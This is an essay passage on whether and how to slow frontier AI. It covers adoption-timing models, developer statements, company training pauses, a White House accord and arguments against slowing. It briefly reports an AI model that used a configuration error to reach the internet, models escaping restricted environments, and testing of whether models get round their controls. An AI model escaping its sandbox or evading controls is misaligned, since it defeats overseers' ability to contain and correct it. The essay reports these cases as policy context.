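In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but doesn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting low-risk sectors use the technology freely while banning it in riskier ones until a set date.

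The dates in the table are illustrations. The model works only if growth stays below the interest rate of 4 per cent, but output in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios grows by 18 per cent a year. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

Instead of that last assumption, Gans (2024) assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, which nearly reverses the conclusion. Delay then postpones the discovery, so faster adoption can be better, especially where it is easy to undo. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, describes the argument for a pause as "a case for learning about those harms during the pause".

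Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Researchers can study in a laboratory whether a model tries to get round its controls, but they could hardly have discovered there whether doctors who work with detection software for months get worse at spotting growths without it. For harms like that, researchers should learn more from staggered adoption than from a general pause, because they could compare hospitals that use the software with similar ones that don't.

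### What the developers asked for

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building AI were asking for ways to slow it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warns that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

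The statement is mainly about controlling AI, but it adds that society may need time too. Some signatories go further in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, thinks society might not be ready for the present rate of progress. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, cautions that pacing would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

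Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposals. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the slowness of politics relative to AI to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for the most serious risks. It also reports that Anthropic proposed wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger safety net. These measures would help people adapt to AI without slowing it.

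In September he called for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the three steps of that plan:

- Companies would admit outside evaluators with much the same access as employees.
- Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

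The November essay adds an outline for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit Amodei wants from Congress is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one, so that people can study it first. In the earlier example of recursive self-improvement, any number of generations fitted into two years. With a three-month wait after each generation, only two would fit into that period, and no later year could contain more than four. That would prevent an explosion, but legislators would still have no chance of keeping up if each generation doubled the speed of research.

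### What had happened by December

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the rule. Freedom Bunker reports that the company bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

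Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is very little time for a school or a parliament. At a four-month doubling time, six weeks is about a third of a doubling. Other companies also kept going, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's own progress had been speeding up, and METR was already examining the company when Amodei made his September appeal, as ETV Bharat notes.

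OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October with tighter security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November the company proposed that developers publish how quickly their pretraining is improving, as a way to measure pace. Thezvi's *AI #196* records that it also released two new models that month.

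Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

The US government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

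The White House has since set some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold their first board reviews by then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

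The laws that American states and cities have passed about AI at work mostly concern fairness. Since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and has banned uses that discriminate. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, which could at least improve the statistics. Since 2023 New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18.

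Companies have stopped for days or weeks, usually to repair their security or improve their models' alignment, but nobody has yet slowed frontier AI to give workers, schools or courts time to adjust.

### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI postpones its benefits as well as its harms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because all of these people will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

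Suppose people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence, and 1,000 years with it if all goes well. Judged by expected lifespan alone, superintelligence is worth building unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 96 per cent. Waiting can still make sense while safety improves quickly. Because roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, a year's delay is well worth it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, but not if it cuts the risk by only half a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

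This is a serious argument against a long pause. But it depends on superintelligence greatly extending life, and it leaves out future generations, who would inherit any permanent damage. Measuring only years of life also misses the loss of political influence, since people could lose it and still live just as long.

Rivalry is the more practical obstacle. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. According to Freedom Bunker, he estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A *Financial Times* column reprinted in The Irish Times compares AI to medicines, which companies must test before selling. It argues that the rules for AI would have to be global, because Anthropic can't control what its competitors do.

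Even openness about progress has risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They found that the race could become more dangerous if there were more teams, or if teams knew more about one another's progress, because a team that sees it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Somebody has to know how fast each company is going in order to set the pace, but inspectors could keep the details confidential. That would avoid some of the danger, though the public would then have to trust the inspectors, as it already has to trust METR about Anthropic.

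Others worry about who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow will protect those laboratories from competition. Scientific American reports that sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. But a warning could be true even if the company profits from it. A law could also exempt small developers and give the power to stop training to more than one body.

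Trump has resisted new safety rules and thinks AI companies should police themselves. His administration also wants the United States to keep its lead, which is the stated purpose of the Super Intelligence Force. Self-policing works best when a company's own interests are at stake, as OpenAI's were when its models were escaping their restricted environments. It works much less well when the harm falls on people outside the company. A developer that delays a model to protect another firm's clerks bears the cost and gets little in return.

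Delay could backfire if a government holds AI back for five years without building a payment system or training inspectors, because it may then face the whole change at once. Haste can also slow a technology down, an argument that *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up in the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022 after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and an AI disaster might similarly provoke a ban that a few months of caution would have avoided.

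### Using AI to adapt faster

If AI can't be held back for long, institutions could use it to catch up, starting with retraining. If AI tutors halved retraining time in the earlier example of a fast transition, the limit on the queue of displaced workers would also halve, from 12 to 6 per cent of the workforce, provided there were still jobs to retrain for.

The effect on learning depends heavily on how students use the tutor. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish secondary school. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in an exam they took on their own. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, prevented this harm. Its users did 127 per cent better in practice, but only about as well in the exam as students without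 a chatbot.

Courts and regulators could use AI to summarise evidence, translate documents and find similar cases, which would shorten unnecessary delays. But the people they deal with will have AI as well. Suppose a court receives and decides 10,000 cases a year. If AI doubles its capacity to 20,000 but makes claims so cheap to bring that 30,000 arrive, its backlog will grow by 10,000 cases a year. The court can't simply turn the new claims away, because some will come from people who had a good case but couldn't afford a lawyer.

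Officials also make mistakes when they trust AI too much. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told a Senate committee chairman that staff members had used AI to help write them. The same year, staff at the US Food and Drug Administration told CNN that the agency's new AI assistant sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but people have less reason to check for errors when they are rare.

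A regulator that uses AI companies' own models to review those companies also depends on the firms it is supposed to restrain. To protect itself from any one company, it could compare the answers of rival companies' models, or run a model on its own computers so that nobody else could change it or switch it off. But it could still lose the staff who can tell a good analysis from a bad one, and in Sahoo's simulation that loss makes recovery impractical.

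AI is most useful for adaptation when it does routine work and leaves people able to do the rest without it. A tax office could give a tenth of its cases to staff who work unaided, so that somebody would still know how to run the office if the software failed or the supplier became a threat. But those cases would cost more per case than the others every year, and a minister looking for savings would be tempted to cut this arrangement first.
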